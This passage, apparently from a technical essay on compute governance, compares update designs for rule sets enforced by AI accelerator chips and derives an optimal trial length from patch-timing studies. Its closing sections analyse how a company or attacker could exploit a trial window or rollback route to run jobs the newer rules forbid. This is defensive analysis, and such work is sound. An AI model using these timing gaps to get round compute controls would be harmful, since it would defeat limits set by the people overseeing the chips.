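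- the operator of an approval server takes one day to decide;
- the approvers take five days to reissue an old text, and 14 days to write, test and sign a corrected one.

In every design, the company has lost 72 × 10,000 = 720,000 accelerator-hours by the time it finds the cause. The table shows the later losses.

| Design | Who must act | Accelerator-hours lost after discovery | What an attacker could use meanwhile |
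|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate fuse | The approvers | 3,380,000 | Nothing older than 42 |
| Trial period, still open | The company | 20,000 | Rule set 41, until the company commits |
| Server approval | The server's operator | 260,000 | Rule set 41, on chips for which the server approves it |
| Reissue of 41 as 43 | The approvers | 1,220,000 | The text of 41, once the approvers have signed it |
| Licence with a minimum of 41 | The company, then the licence issuer | 20,000 if the issuer renews it, otherwise 1,000,000 | Rule set 41, until the licence runs out |
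| Baseline fallback | The company, then the approvers | 1,700,000 | Any hole in the baseline, at any time |

With an immediate fuse, the chips raise their floor to 42 at the first start, so the company has to wait 14 days for a corrected rule set and then spend two hours installing it. The 10,000 accelerators are idle for all 338 hours. If the update is still on trial when the company finds the fault, they are idle only for the two hours of installation. If the company had committed the update on the second day, a day before it found the fault, they would be idle for as long as with the fuse.

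Server approval and licences help only if the chips' own floor is still at 41. The licence row assumes the company's licence expires ten days after discovery. If the issuer won't renew it with the same minimum, the company has to run rule set 42 again for the last 98 hours before the corrected version is in place.

Reissuing 41 is nine days faster than writing a correction, but it also drops the new condition on linked accelerators.

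For the baseline, the table assumes that the company can fall back to the basic rules whenever it likes and that those rules allow half of the blocked work. If the chips could fall back only when their rule set expired, which takes three months in the example from Aarne and Petrie, the corrected rule set would arrive first and the baseline would save nothing.

Most of the differences in repair time come from waiting for people, since the technical work takes two hours in each design. The fastest repairs are those the company can start by itself, but it could also use them to escape the new condition.

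Engineers who run ordinary AI services use both kinds of repair. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 6.3 per cent of mitigations reversed a bad configuration change and 13.0 per cent fixed the configuration in place. A design that permits only forward repairs is therefore not unusual in itself, though those engineers presumably didn't need signatures from several governments to make a repair.

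The company could reduce its losses in any of these designs by updating a few chips first. Suppose it installs 42 on 1,000 accelerators and again finds the fault after three days. Even with an immediate fuse, it loses 41,000 accelerator-hours in total, compared with 740,000 if it runs a reversible trial on the whole fleet at once.

But the pilot may take longer to reveal the fault. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes that testing progresses in proportion to the share of users who have the update. On that assumption, a pilot on one per cent of the fleet would need 300 days to reveal a fault that would appear in three days across the whole fleet. A limit that blocks a tenth of all work should show up much sooner, but a rule that affects one job in a million might not.

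### How long a trial should last

A longer trial catches more faults but leaves the older rules open to an attacker for longer. A simple model balances the two, using five quantities:

- d, the length of the trial in days;
- p, the probability that the new rule set has a fault;
- L, the extra loss if the company finds the fault after committing;
- T, the average number of days before a fault comes to light;
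- a, the cost of each day's exposure to the older rules.

Suppose that a fault which nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light on any day. The discovery time then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that a fault is still hidden after d days is e^(−d/T). The expected cost of the trial is

cost = p·L·e^(−d/T) + a·d.

One more day of trial reduces the first term by about (pL/T)·e^(−d/T) and adds a to the second. The cost is lowest when these are equal, which gives

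d = T·ln(pL/(aT)).

This holds if pL is greater than aT. Otherwise even the first day of delay does more harm than it prevents, and the company should commit at once.

If p = 0.02, L = 1,000, T = 3 and a = 0.5, then pL = 20 and aT = 1.5, so d = 3 × ln(13.3), or about 7.8 days. By then the trial has revealed 92.5 per cent of faults. The expected loss is 5.4 units, compared with 20 for committing immediately and 15 for a trial of 30 days. In the fleet example, blowing the fuse immediately and finding the fault too late loses 3,360,000 more accelerator-hours than finding it during a trial. If L equals that difference, one unit is 3,360 accelerator-hours.

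The formula has the same form as an older rule by Goel and Okumoto for when to stop testing software and release it, except that the exposure cost replaces the cost of further testing. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates that rule, which also includes a case where it is best to do no testing.

The answer changes considerably with the inputs:

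| Change to the starting values | Best trial length |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 days |
| Fault probability of 0.18 | 14.4 days |
| Late loss of 357, as with a five-day reissue | 4.7 days |
| Exposure cost of 2 a day | 3.6 days |
| Average discovery time of 1 day | 3.7 days |
| Average discovery time of 10 days | 13.9 days |
| Average discovery time of 30 days | 8.6 days |
| Average discovery time of 40 days or more | Commit at once |

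In the last four rows, slower discovery lengthens the best trial only up to a point. If faults take 40 days to appear on average, no trial catches enough of them to justify the exposure. For a rule that wrongly blocks rare work, it makes more sense to reduce L by making reissues faster.

An average of three days is plausible for faults that automatic monitoring can detect. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) reports experiments in which detection took between 52 and 63 hours on average. Faults in security patches have taken longer to emerge. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of 112 patches, which gives the table's fault probability of 0.18. The median time before anyone announced a problem was 17.5 days, but the mean was 64.2 days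 because a few faults took very long to surface.

An exponential distribution fits those patches badly. Its standard deviation equals its mean, but the patches had a standard deviation of 117 days. With their fault rate and the other starting values, the formula gives a recommendation of 110 days if T comes from the mean and 67 days if it comes from the median. Beattie and colleagues suggested applying patches after 10 or 30 days. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) cites a finding that most faults in patches come to light within 30 days, which supports waiting 30 days rather than 10.

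*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at projects that delay automatic updates to the software they depend on. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3 per cent used seven days. This doesn't confirm the 7.8, because most projects with a known motive wanted protection from malicious releases, and many had simply responded to a warning from a security tool.

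### What the formula leaves out

Giving the trial a fixed length is a simplification. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes tests at Netflix that engineers can check continuously without raising the rate of false alarms above a chosen level. A trial that uses such tests can stop as soon as there is enough evidence of a fault.

The model also leaves out the work that a fault blocks during the trial, so it can't show the advantage of starting with 1,000 accelerators. And it treats T as fixed, although T depends on what other companies do. Beattie and colleagues say their advice to wait would work much less well if everyone followed it, since somebody has to install a patch first to discover that it is faulty.

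For the permissive fault, T could be very long, because a company has no reason to complain when the chips wrongly allow its job, as it will when they wrongly refuse one. The approvers would need to look for such faults themselves, with test jobs or a comparison tool like AWS's.

The most serious omission is an attacker who waits for the trial period. The term a·d treats the danger as equal on every day, but an attacker can choose when to strike, while defenders usually have to act in set time slots. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* also notes the attacker's advantage in timing. Publishing rule set 42 helps the attacker too, because comparing it with 41 reveals what 41 failed to forbid.

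Suppose an attacker will certainly use the trial to run a job that only 41 allows, and the job takes five days and does K units of harm. A trial just short of five days results in a loss of about 6.3 units and is too short for the job to finish, unless the attacker can save its progress and resume during the next trial. The supposedly best trial of 7.8 days results in a loss of 5.4 + K units. The shorter trial is better if K exceeds about 0.9 units, or 3,000 accelerator-hours.

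If the job takes only minutes, shortening the trial doesn't help, because a trial of any length costs an extra K. The company should then run the full 7.8-day trial if K is below 14.6 units, and commit at once if K is higher.
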